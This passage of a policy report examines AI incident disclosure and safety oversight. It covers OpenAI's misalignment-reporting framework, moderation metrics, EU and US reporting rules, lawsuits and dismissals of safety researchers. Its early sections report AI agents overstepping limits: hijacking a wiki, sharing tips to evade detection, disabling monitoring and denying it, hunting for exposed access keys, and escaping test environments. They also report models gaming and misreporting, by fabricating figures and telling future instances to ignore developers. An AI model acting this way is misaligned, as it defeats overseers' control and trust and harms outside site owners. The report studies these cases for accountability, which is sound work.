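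Sydney Von Arx of the non-profit Nightingale and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. About half of the accounts had names that pointed to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" (Nairametrics' *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (2026)). The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed its role the next day.

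Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had already known about the wiki activity for weeks. If so, they probably knew when the company published its long report on Hugging Face on 26 August. OpenAI says the wiki activity was unrelated and would not have belonged in that report (Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*). According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI later said it had kept quiet because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had reported before.

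The first reason may be correct under the company's own definitions, although one outside researcher, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London, called the activity a hacking attempt. OpenAI had a process for disclosing break-ins but none for a model that takes over someone's website without breaking in, so it did not report the incident. The law had a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki incident does not fit neatly into either category.

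The second reason is weaker. A second case of the same behaviour is evidence that the first was not a one-off, which an outsider would want to know. It could also have helped people inside the company. Agents on the internal server and on the wiki were doing the same thing in the same spring, so anyone who had seen both would have had good reason to suspect that the models had picked up the habit in training.

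Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* cites a Reuters report that some OpenAI employees wanted to look closely at the case and met resistance, including from the company's legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation. A written record of who asked for an investigation and who, if anyone, refused would settle the dispute.

The wiki's moderator noticed first but had no authority over the agents and no obvious person to contact. A company whose agents act on other people's websites needs a contact address that outsiders can find and an employee who must answer messages sent to it. Independent security researchers told Frenkel and colleagues that OpenAI at first disregarded flaws they had reported.

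### Deciding what to publish

After the wiki story broke, OpenAI wrote on X that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*). On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of earlier cases.

Under OpenAI's framework for reporting unexpected model behaviour, any employee can flag a possible case. The safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether the case affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks within the framework.

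| Track | Which cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Those that need little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Those that need more technical review first | 12 business days |
| Large investigation, or "slow track" | Complex ones, for example where OpenAI may have to notify another organisation | None fixed |

OpenAI's main argument, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, is that its past disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", because it had often waited until it could put several cases into one report or add them to a new model's documentation. Publishing before anyone understands the cause is an improvement. OpenAI still can't explain why its agents turned off their monitoring, so staff could otherwise have waited a very long time to disclose it.

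The other argument is that decisions about AI development need evidence that outsiders can examine. OpenAI holds this view, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, and thinks there is no industry-wide standard yet for which cases developers should disclose. It hopes its framework will be a first step, and wants to write more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

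The framework most needs those criteria. For now, senior safety and alignment staff decide what to publish, and they work for the company that the report may embarrass. Gulf News points out that the scheme is voluntary and run by OpenAI itself. A wiki case flagged under these rules would get a proper review, but the reviewers could still conclude that it resembled something already reported. Requiring them to record a reason for each refusal, and letting the board committee read the list, would make it harder to dismiss a case without good grounds.

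The slow track is the other weak point, because it handles the worst cases. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident would have been on it. There are fair reasons not to fix a date, since an early report can reveal a flaw that another company hasn't repaired yet, and a rushed one can be wrong. But OpenAI's conduct in July shows that it could have set a deadline. Before it had a framework, it published a short notice two days after the alert and the full technical report five weeks later. A rule requiring a short notice within a week, with details to follow, would be less demanding than that.

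Time limits also don't shorten the time it takes to notice an incident, so a company can meet a six-day target every time and still publish a month after the event. One of the six reports concerns an unreleased model that wrote instructions into its own working summaries, including one for its next instance to ignore the developer's messages. This happened on 18 July, and OpenAI found it on 9 August, according to Mediafax. In another case, the model searched for other people's exposed access keys to get some revenue figures, failed to get the figures and made them up. That took ten days to find.

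As with its threat reports, OpenAI chose these six cases, and it says they don't show how often models misbehave. In one report, though, it does give a rate for instructions to hide mistakes or other misbehaviour, which it detected in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.27% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. This eightfold fall is encouraging if the monitors are equally good at spotting such instructions in both models, which is hard to know. Still, outsiders would learn more from regular figures like these than from any number of individual cases.

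Doubts also remain about incidents OpenAI doesn't volunteer. NDTV notes that the company acknowledged some only after outsiders had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. A yearly count of the incidents the company found itself and those it first learned of from others would show whether this is improving.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Frenkel and colleagues report that OpenAI's competitors Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed similar incidents, in which advanced models escaped their test environments and attacked other computer systems without the company's knowledge. Comparison is limited because far more detail is available about OpenAI's case, partly because of its own long report.

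Anthropic's case had a simpler cause. According to Nairametrics, a configuration error gave its models internet access during hacking tests, and three versions of Claude then got into the systems of three organisations. Checking each test's settings before it starts would address that error directly, but it would have done less for OpenAI, where the agents got out through software that staff had deliberately given them. Both companies needed someone to notice that a test had reached computers outside the company, and neither noticed in time.

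Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI were also slow to tell the public about incidents, disclosing them months after they happened, according to the Indian Express. OpenAI was quicker with its notice about Hugging Face, which came ten days after the break-in began, but its silence about the wiki came in the same summer. A company's best disclosure is therefore a poor guide to its usual practice.

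The release rules described earlier don't settle the matter either. Whether a council, a leadership team or a designated officer decides on launches, an engineer still needs to know who can stop a test on a Saturday night. The authority to stop a test is separate from the authority to launch, and the July incident is the best available argument for writing down who holds it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Frenkel and colleagues that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI, and blamed very bad security and sloppy training. OpenAI's models do account for the largest number of known worrying cases, but that count partly reflects how much the company has published and how closely outsiders have examined it, so it can't establish that other companies' models behave better.

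METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track all such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. The investigators would need to run the models involved and study their training data, which is much more access than a published report provides. This would also help explain why the models acted as they did, a question OpenAI's responders did not ask on 5 July.

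## Measuring results and answering to regulators and the public

Companies publish many figures about the safety of their products, and nearly all of them can improve while users get no safer. Regulators, judges and customers rely on these figures anyway, because outsiders can't see deleted posts or private conversations. Before treating a change as good news, a reader should ask what else could have caused it.

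### What the common measures hide

| Measure | What it helps with | How it can improve with no gain in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Items removed | Showing how much enforcement a company does | Spammers post more, so there is more to remove |
| Prevalence | Estimating what users see | The company narrows its rules |
| Share found before a user report | Judging how well software detects known abuse | Reporting gets harder |
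| Time to action | Spotting backlogs | Staff do the easy cases first, or start the clock later |
| Decisions reversed on appeal | Finding wrongful removals | People give up appealing |
| Harmful replies per million conversations | Estimating how often an AI product does harm | The software that grades replies misses a new kind of harm |
| Safeguard failures in tests | Comparing two versions of a model | Testers reuse attacks that engineers have already blocked |
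| Referrals to the police | Showing how often a company involves the police | Staff report more harmless people |

Companies often quote the share of violations they found before anyone reported them. Suppose a company finds 900 bad posts itself and users report another 100, so the share is 90%. If the company then makes its reporting form so tedious that users report only 50, the share rises to about 95%, even though 50 more bad posts stay up.

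According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*, reporting illegal content on Facebook or Instagram used to take 11 to 20 clicks and required a legal justification. A warning also advised users to consult a lawyer first. Meta has promised the European Commission a two-click process within four months. If it works, users will report more, and the share of illegal content that Meta finds before users do should fall. Some journalists will probably describe that as a decline in safety.

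Reversals on appeal are a similarly flawed measure of mistakes. Until now, users appealing a removal by Meta couldn't explain why they thought the decision was wrong. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 posts, users appeal 20 of the removals, and reviewers who see no explanation reverse ten. The company can report that it corrected ten errors, but 90 remain. Under the new commitments, users can add a written explanation and up to three attachments, so reversals may go up even if Meta makes no more mistakes than before.

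The choice of denominator can also make the same performance look excellent or mediocre. Meta's figure of under 0.1%, mentioned earlier, is the share of all content that it wrongly removes. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Meta also said that over 90% of removals on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram were correct. If a company removes 1% of all content and a tenth of those removals are mistakes, it wrongly removes 0.1% of all content, but users whose posts were removed will care more about the 10% error rate.

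The number of flagged items can fall because detection has improved. According to The Indian Express (2026), images flagged by OpenAI's new classifier for child abuse material are about twice as likely to be real cases, which saves reviewers a lot of work. A company that adopted it would report far fewer flagged images without protecting children any less.

Time to action is usually an average or a median, so it hides the slowest cases. If a platform removes 90 bad posts within an hour and ten others after a week, the median is under an hour, but those ten may have reached more people than all the rest. Counting each post's views before removal would capture this exposure.

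### Estimating prevalence from a sample

Prevalence is the share of views on a platform that go to material that breaks its rules. Staff estimate it by checking a random sample of views against the rules. They sample views rather than posts because a post with a million views matters more than one with three. Prevalence includes material that neither software nor users caught, so it is the best single measure of how much rule-breaking material people see.

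If reviewers check 10,000 views and find five violations, the estimated violation rate is 0.05%, but the number of violations in a sample this small depends heavily on chance. A method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time gives a range of about 0.016% to 0.117%. On a service with 10 billion views a day, a rate of 0.05% would mean 5 million violating views, and the true number could plausibly be anything from 1.6 million to 11.7 million.

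Next quarter the reviewers check another 10,000 views and find three violations, down from five. The company could announce that violations fell by 40%. But if the true rate had stayed at 0.05%, a sample of this size would still contain three or fewer violations about 27% of the time. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the true rate fell, and readers can't judge this if the press release leaves out the sample size.

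To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 0.05% to 0.04%, the company would need to check about 700,000 views in each quarter. At 30 seconds a view, that is nearly 6,000 hours of work, or about a dozen full-time reviewers. Companies can reduce this work by checking more of the views that a classifier flags as suspicious and then giving each of those views less weight in the total.

A bigger sample doesn't correct reviewers' mistakes. If a sample of 10,000 views contains five real violations and reviewers wrongly mark one harmless view in 1,000 as a violation, they will add about ten false ones, and the measured prevalence will be three times the true figure. A company can therefore change its prevalence figure by retraining the people who label the sample. When Meta reported more nudity and violent content in the third quarter of 2025, it attributed the rise largely to changes in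 reviewer training and procedures. That may well be right, but if so, nobody can compare those figures with earlier ones.

### Measuring harm from an AI assistant

AI companies can sample conversations the way platforms sample views. If a company checks 100,000 random conversations and finds two in which its model gave a harmful reply, the estimated rate is 20 per million, with a 95% range of about 2 to 72. At a billion conversations a day, that is 20,000 harmful replies a day, with a range of about 2,400 to 72,000. To tell whether the next model is better, the company would need a far larger sample of private conversations, some of them about illness or abuse. Software can do most of the grading, but staff still have to read enough conversations to know how often the software is wrong.

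Results also depend on whether a company counts users or messages. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users then, so that was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts. The share of users is the better guide to how many people may need help, but neither figure measures how often ChatGPT replied badly.

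In OpenAI's tests, its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous model. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The comparison between the two models is more useful, as long as the newer one wasn't trained on the test conversations.

A low failure rate can make a safeguard look stronger than it is, because attackers can keep trying. If a safeguard fails in 0.3% of attempts, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. A company should therefore report how much effort its testers put in as well as how often they succeeded.

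OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026. According to Geo News (2026), teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. The average is reassuring about typical users, but up to 20,000 of every million teenagers could be using it for these long stretches, and parents worry most about them.

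OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Many conversations end within any given five minutes anyway. If 40% would have ended without a reminder, the reminder had little effect. OpenAI could measure the effect by withholding the reminder from a random group of users for a few weeks and comparing them with users who still receive it.

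On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media published tests of ChatGPT for Teens, the version OpenAI launched in August. The testers used more than a dozen accounts and found that parents often got late alerts, or none, when a teenager's account discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account can take hours and that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none of these produced a timely alert. A test this small can show that alerts fail, but not how often they fail across millions of families. If linking does take hours, parents also have to wait that long for the protection to start.

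The first edition of OpenAI's Community Safety Report, on violence prevention, is due in early 2027. So far the company has published only its third-quarter count of police referrals, which Rijo notes came without a baseline. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, adds that ChatGPT will be able to end chats that show signs of a user fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Counts of ended chats and paused accounts will be easy to publish, and they will rise if OpenAI makes the feature more sensitive. The report would be more useful if it gave the share of referrals that police found worthwhile, the number of accounts OpenAI restored after a mistake, and the results of checking a random sample of unflagged conversations.

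### Meta's change of rules in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and use automated detection mainly for illegal content and serious violations. For less serious violations, it would wait for someone to report a post. Critics predicted a large increase in abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Meta could let through 277 million more harmful items a year. The forecast drew on Meta's past enforcement and assumed that this enforcement would almost stop in several areas.

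Meta reported a large fall in enforcement and a much smaller change in prevalence. In the first quarter of 2025, it removed about 1.6 billion items, down from nearly 2.4 billion the quarter before. Much of the fall was in spam. Actions against hateful posts on Facebook fell to 3.4 million, the lowest number since 2018. Meta also said it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by about half.

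Prevalence on Facebook stayed level in most categories. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, an increase of 29% to 50%. At 10 billion views a day, that increase would mean 2 to 3 million more daily views of violent and graphic content. Meta attributed it partly to more people sharing such material and partly to its own work on reducing mistakes, openly acknowledging a trade-off.

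These figures probably understate the change, because Meta measures prevalence against its current rules. A post insulting immigrants that broke the old rules but complies with the new ones is no longer counted, even if more people see it than before. Meta could measure how much the rule change lowered reported prevalence by having reviewers label the same sample under both the December 2024 rules and the new ones.

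Outside evidence points towards more harm but is weaker. In June 2025 the campaign organisations UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out published a survey of about 7,000 users in 86 countries, all from groups that often face abuse. One in six said they had experienced gender-based or sexual violence on Meta's platforms, and 92% were worried that harmful content was increasing. People with bad experiences are more likely to answer a campaign's survey, so the results can't give a rate for all users. They do include reports of harm from people whom Meta's samples may treat as ordinary viewers.

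Outside researchers need data from platforms to measure results better. Hickey and colleagues (2025) compared large samples of posts on X from before and after Elon Musk bought the company, and found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher in the months after the purchase. They could apply one definition of hate speech throughout, so a change in the company's rules didn't affect the result. X ended free access to such data in 2023, which makes the study hard to repeat.

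### Reports, audits and fines under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers that kind of access. They must also publish moderation reports twice a year, covering user reports, their own enforcement, the accuracy of their automated tools and the outcome of appeals. The largest platforms must also report how many moderators they have for each EU language. Companies have used a common template for data collected since July 2025, which makes their reports easier to compare.

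An outside auditor must check the largest services every year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, an obvious weakness, though the act forbids fees that depend on the result and limits how long one firm can keep the job. After the audit, the company has a month to respond to the recommendations and must explain any it rejects. The AliExpress audit described earlier shows why these audits are worth having.

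The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its yearly worldwide turnover. By 3 December 2026 it had reached 20 preliminary findings of a breach and fined three companies, according to *Soziale Medien* on the German newspaper site inSüdthüringen.

| Company | Fine | Main failing |
|---|---|---|
| X, December 2025 | €120 million | Misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and too little data for researchers |
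| Temu, May 2026 | €200 million | An inadequate risk assessment |
| AliExpress, July 2026 | €550 million | Breaches over illegal goods on its marketplace |

The fine against X was the first under the Digital Services Act, and the case took almost two years. According to Bellissens's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission considered X's blue checkmark a misleading sign that an account was certified, since X sold it to anyone who paid. All three breaches concerned what users and outsiders could find out, not a failure to remove particular posts. That makes it hard to call the fine censorship, but in Washington the argument was about free speech from the start. X appealed, and in September 2026 the United States asked the court to let it intervene on Musk's side, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says 'ready to defend' X fine* (2026).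 A year after the decision, the court has not ruled.

Critics say the Commission is too hesitant. The Commission replies that its decisions have to survive in court, and that it prefers better services to penalties. The dates support the critics to some extent. The investigation that led to this month's preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertising began in April 2024, according to *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026), and Meta still has months to reply. But in another case, Meta promised two-click reporting without being fined, and users should have the new form within four months, while X's users are still waiting for the result of an appeal.

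The Temu case illustrates how the Commission now checks more than the numbers a company reports. In November it reached a preliminary view that Temu's safeguards, as well as its risk assessment, are inadequate. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu closes individual shops, but a trader can run several and keep selling through the others. So Temu could truthfully report thousands of closed shops while the same people kept selling unsafe toys. A better measure would be the share of banned traders who are selling again a month later.

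### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027 (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to get this status, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The company will have to assess systemic risks, pay for a yearly audit and give approved researchers access to data.

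It is less clear how much of ChatGPT this covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service that counts as a search engine because it answers questions, including by searching the web. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that the duties will apply to the search function and that many questions will be answered only as the Commission supervises the service. Excluding a conversation in which a teenager tells ChatGPT about wanting to die would make little sense, because the Commission's list of risks includes minors and mental well-being. But if ChatGPT never searched the web during that conversation, OpenAI could argue that it wasn't a search. The company's first risk assessment should show which interpretation it has adopted.

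### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

The Digital Services Act's regular reports are too slow for an emergency, so newer rules set deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving the most advanced AI models. The EU deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI means general-purpose AI. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

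| Rule | Event | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | When the company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days | The same |
| EU code | A death | 10 days | The same |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | The same |
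| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | When the company discovers it |
| SB 53 | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The same |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | When the company determines that it happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe so |
| RAISE Act | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | When the company discovers the risk |

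The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to meet the EU AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents without undue delay (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). After the first report, companies must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

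New York's reporting deadline is the strictest of the three for most incidents, and its starting point is well drafted because it keeps a company from delaying a report by never formally deciding that an incident happened. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours also start when the company has facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident happened, whatever its staff concluded. The EU deadline is more lenient, and for the Hugging Face break-in, the reporting period would have started only when OpenAI linked the attack to its own models.

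The public will learn little from these reports. New York exempts them from its public records law, and its new AI oversight office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2028. Some secrecy is justified because a report may describe a flaw that others could exploit, but outsiders won't be able to check whether a company reported a particular event. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. These summaries matter because the July break-in came from a test, not a product on sale.

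The RAISE Act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is a modest cost for large developers, which under the act have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Publicity and attention from the state's attorney general, who announced an AI enforcement unit in November, will probably matter more. Illinois has a similar law that also starts in January and adds independent audits.

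### Events that fit no category

OpenAI probably had no legal deadline for reporting the German wiki case, which, as The Next Web noted, doesn't fit the EU code's categories cleanly. The code mentions near misses, but companies only have to include them as background in reports on actual incidents, so a near miss alone doesn't require a report.

California's law comes closer. It counts an incident as critical if a model uses deceptive techniques to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, but only "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). An analysis for the California Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Sharing tips on a wiki probably falls short of that. The October case in which an agent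 weakened OpenAI's monitoring and then denied it fits the deception part of the test much better, but the company first has to judge whether the incident raised the risk of a catastrophe.

With a lower threshold, officials could miss serious cases among the trivial ones. If every agent that reached a forbidden website triggered a report, they would receive thousands, most of them trivial. A sensible middle course would be immediate reports for harm and a quarterly log with a line on each lesser case, so that officials could spot patterns across the small cases.

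OpenAI's voluntary disclosure framework fills part of the gap for now, because it also covers cases that harmed nobody and aren't part of a pattern (The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026)). But OpenAI can change or drop it without breaking any law.

### Settlements, state lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission

Unlike reporting rules, lawsuits can make a company pay for harm that no rule anticipated. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by most US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. Geo News puts the cost at up to $18 billion and TechCentral.ie at nearly $16.7 billion. Meta also agreed to limit teenagers' use of the two services. The lower figure is about a month of Meta's revenue and exceeds the largest fine the European Commission could impose on Meta under the Digital Services Act, which TechCentral.ie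 puts at over $13 billion.

The states also accused Meta of concealing its own research on the harm. One strength of litigation is that plaintiffs can demand internal documents that no transparency report would include. But this also discourages companies from studying how their products affect children, since the findings can be used against them. A legal duty to do the research reduces this problem, because a company that didn't do it would be breaking the law.

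In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI. According to the Indian Express, they allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI made it agreeable to win users' trust, which reinforced delusions and helped people plan violence. The states' case concerns the design of the product for everyone, whereas the suits by the Tumbler Ridge families mainly concern what OpenAI did after reading one person's conversations. Average use of under 15 minutes a day helps OpenAI's defence only a little, because the allegations concern the minority for whom ChatGPT became more than a tool they used briefly. The states' strongest evidence would be internal experiments in which a more agreeable version kept people talking for longer, and records of what staff knew about the effects. California's attorney general is also reportedly investigating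 the Hugging Face break-in, and 15 states have demanded that evidence about it be kept.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began its own inquiry in the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios also reported that people at other AI companies had received such demands.

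The agency is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it doesn't have to prove that an event met a statutory definition of an incident. If a company tells customers that it monitors its agents and the monitoring was off, that could count as deception even if nobody was hurt. The agency might therefore be able to act on the wiki case, although the reporting laws don't cover it. But companies may respond by promising less, and their published safety commitments are among the few things outsiders can hold them to. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

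## Protecting dissent and checking the company from outside

Regulators learn most of what they know about a company's risks from its staff or from documents they wrote. The company pays these people, and it usually earns more if its products launch on time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists holding no equity in the evaluated company as one condition of independence. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in equity, so few internal launch reviewers would meet that condition.

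### How the conflict of interest works

A company can have a financial reason to reject a worthwhile safeguard even when everyone involved is honest. For example, a safeguard might cost a company $5 million a year and prevent $20 million of harm to users, of which the company would bear only $3 million through refunds, fines and lost customers. The safeguard would make everyone together $15 million better off but the company $2 million worse off, so a manager who refuses to fund it is doing a good job by the company's own accounts. The company would gain from the safeguard if it bore more than a quarter of the harm, which is the economic case for fines and lawsuits.

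Launch dates have a similar effect. Managers often fix the date before the review starts, so a reviewer who finds a problem in the last week has to ask for a visible delay to prevent a harm that hasn't happened yet. A reviewer who reports to the person launching the product may never ask. Competitors add to the pressure. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after Anthropic refused a demand on safety grounds, and that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

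Investors now matter more. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic has since done so. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time on the day Axios published employees' warnings about unreleased models. The fall may have had nothing to do with the warnings, but a listed company has a new reason to dislike such publicity.

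### Staff cuts and the case for leaner teams

Jackson (2025) writes in *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future* that many scholars think the field has reached a turning point, mostly for the worse. According to Citron and Waldman's *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, the biggest social media companies had hundreds of trust and safety employees and thousands of contractors by the mid-2010s, and the field went on to acquire its own conferences and journal. Then companies began firing these staff, removing safety features and tolerating more abuse. Citron and Waldman argue that the field is turning into compliance work rather than collapsing, with paperwork replacing the collaborations that once pushed for safer products.

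Meta's record on scam adverts fits this account, because in the Commission's view years of risk assessments barely reduced the risk. But paperwork has some value, because a regulator can fine a company for getting a written assessment wrong. European law also gives a compliance chief protection from dismissal that the old safety teams never had.

*Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) draws on workshops with 33 practitioners from companies and civil society to argue that platforms put new technology and expansion first, which leaves user safety chronically underfunded. The participants largely agreed on what good moderation looks like, so a lack of knowledge was not the obstacle. But people tend to think their own field needs more money, and the workshops did not measure how much harm more funding would have prevented.

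Twitter is Blackwell's starkest example. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, he halved its workforce, cut nearly a third of the trust and safety team, and restored more than 6,000 banned accounts. By those figures, the team lost a smaller share than the whole company did, so the cuts alone don't show that Musk singled out safety. Restoring the accounts is better evidence of a change in priorities, because it saved no money.

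Companies reply that headcount is a poor measure, because software now does much of the work and does it better. Meta's internal tests, described earlier, are the main evidence for this. The companies are probably right about copies of known images and mass-produced scam adverts, and people shouldn't have to do that work by hand. The reply is weaker for judgement about new products, because a classifier can't object to a launch date or warn executives about poorly monitored tests, as employees did at OpenAI.

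Frequent leadership changes also weaken objections, because an objector needs standing in the company. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI moved its first head of preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024, and that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role by April 2025. OpenAI said it had restructured the work and put governance under its Safety Advisory Group. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's head of safety systems announced that he was leaving days before the Hugging Face break-in.

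### Where an OpenAI employee can take a concern

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns and contractors. It separates misconduct from "AI safety concerns", which include gaps in testing and failures to follow the Preparedness Framework.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to go | Manager, HR, legal, security, compliance, or an anonymous Integrity Line | Normal discussion at work first, then compliance or the Integrity Line |
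| First reply | Within 2 business days, as a target | No time stated |
| Later news | An update within 30 days, barring unusual circumstances | Notice when the review ends |
| What the company examines | Whether anyone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people decided, with enough information |
| How high it can go | The audit committee, if serious | Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

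OpenAI bans retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, and says staff may go to an outside authority without telling the company first. It gives a fair reason for handling safety concerns less formally: they need a lot of context, and people can disagree about them in good faith.

The review's weak point is the question it addresses. An employee who thinks the right people had all the facts and still chose wrongly may be told only that those people had the authority to choose. The two employees who emailed executives about the tests could have received that answer. Compliance staff, working with company experts, also decide whether a concern reaches the board. A better rule would send the committee every concern about senior leaders' own decisions.

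The committee would then need people to read them. Not For Private Gain points out that its members are part-time directors and that there is no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. In September 2026 the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was the only director of the non-profit foundation who did not also sit on the board of the company it oversees. OpenAI had promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware a second such director within a year of its October 2025 restructuring.

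OpenAI's list of misconduct includes disclosing confidential information to third parties without permission and "using non-approved communication channels".

### The dismissals of October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article published in Hindustan Times.

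The dispute began over models' chains of thought, after Balesni and others proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI started looking for the source. According to Balesni, its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit, who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Greenblatt denies being the source. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI fired them in simultaneous meetings.

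OpenAI defended the firings in a 9 October note, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI wrote that an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in public. It said that it preferred to keep employment matters private, but that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, forgives honest mistakes and would still bring in outside assessors. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the firings.

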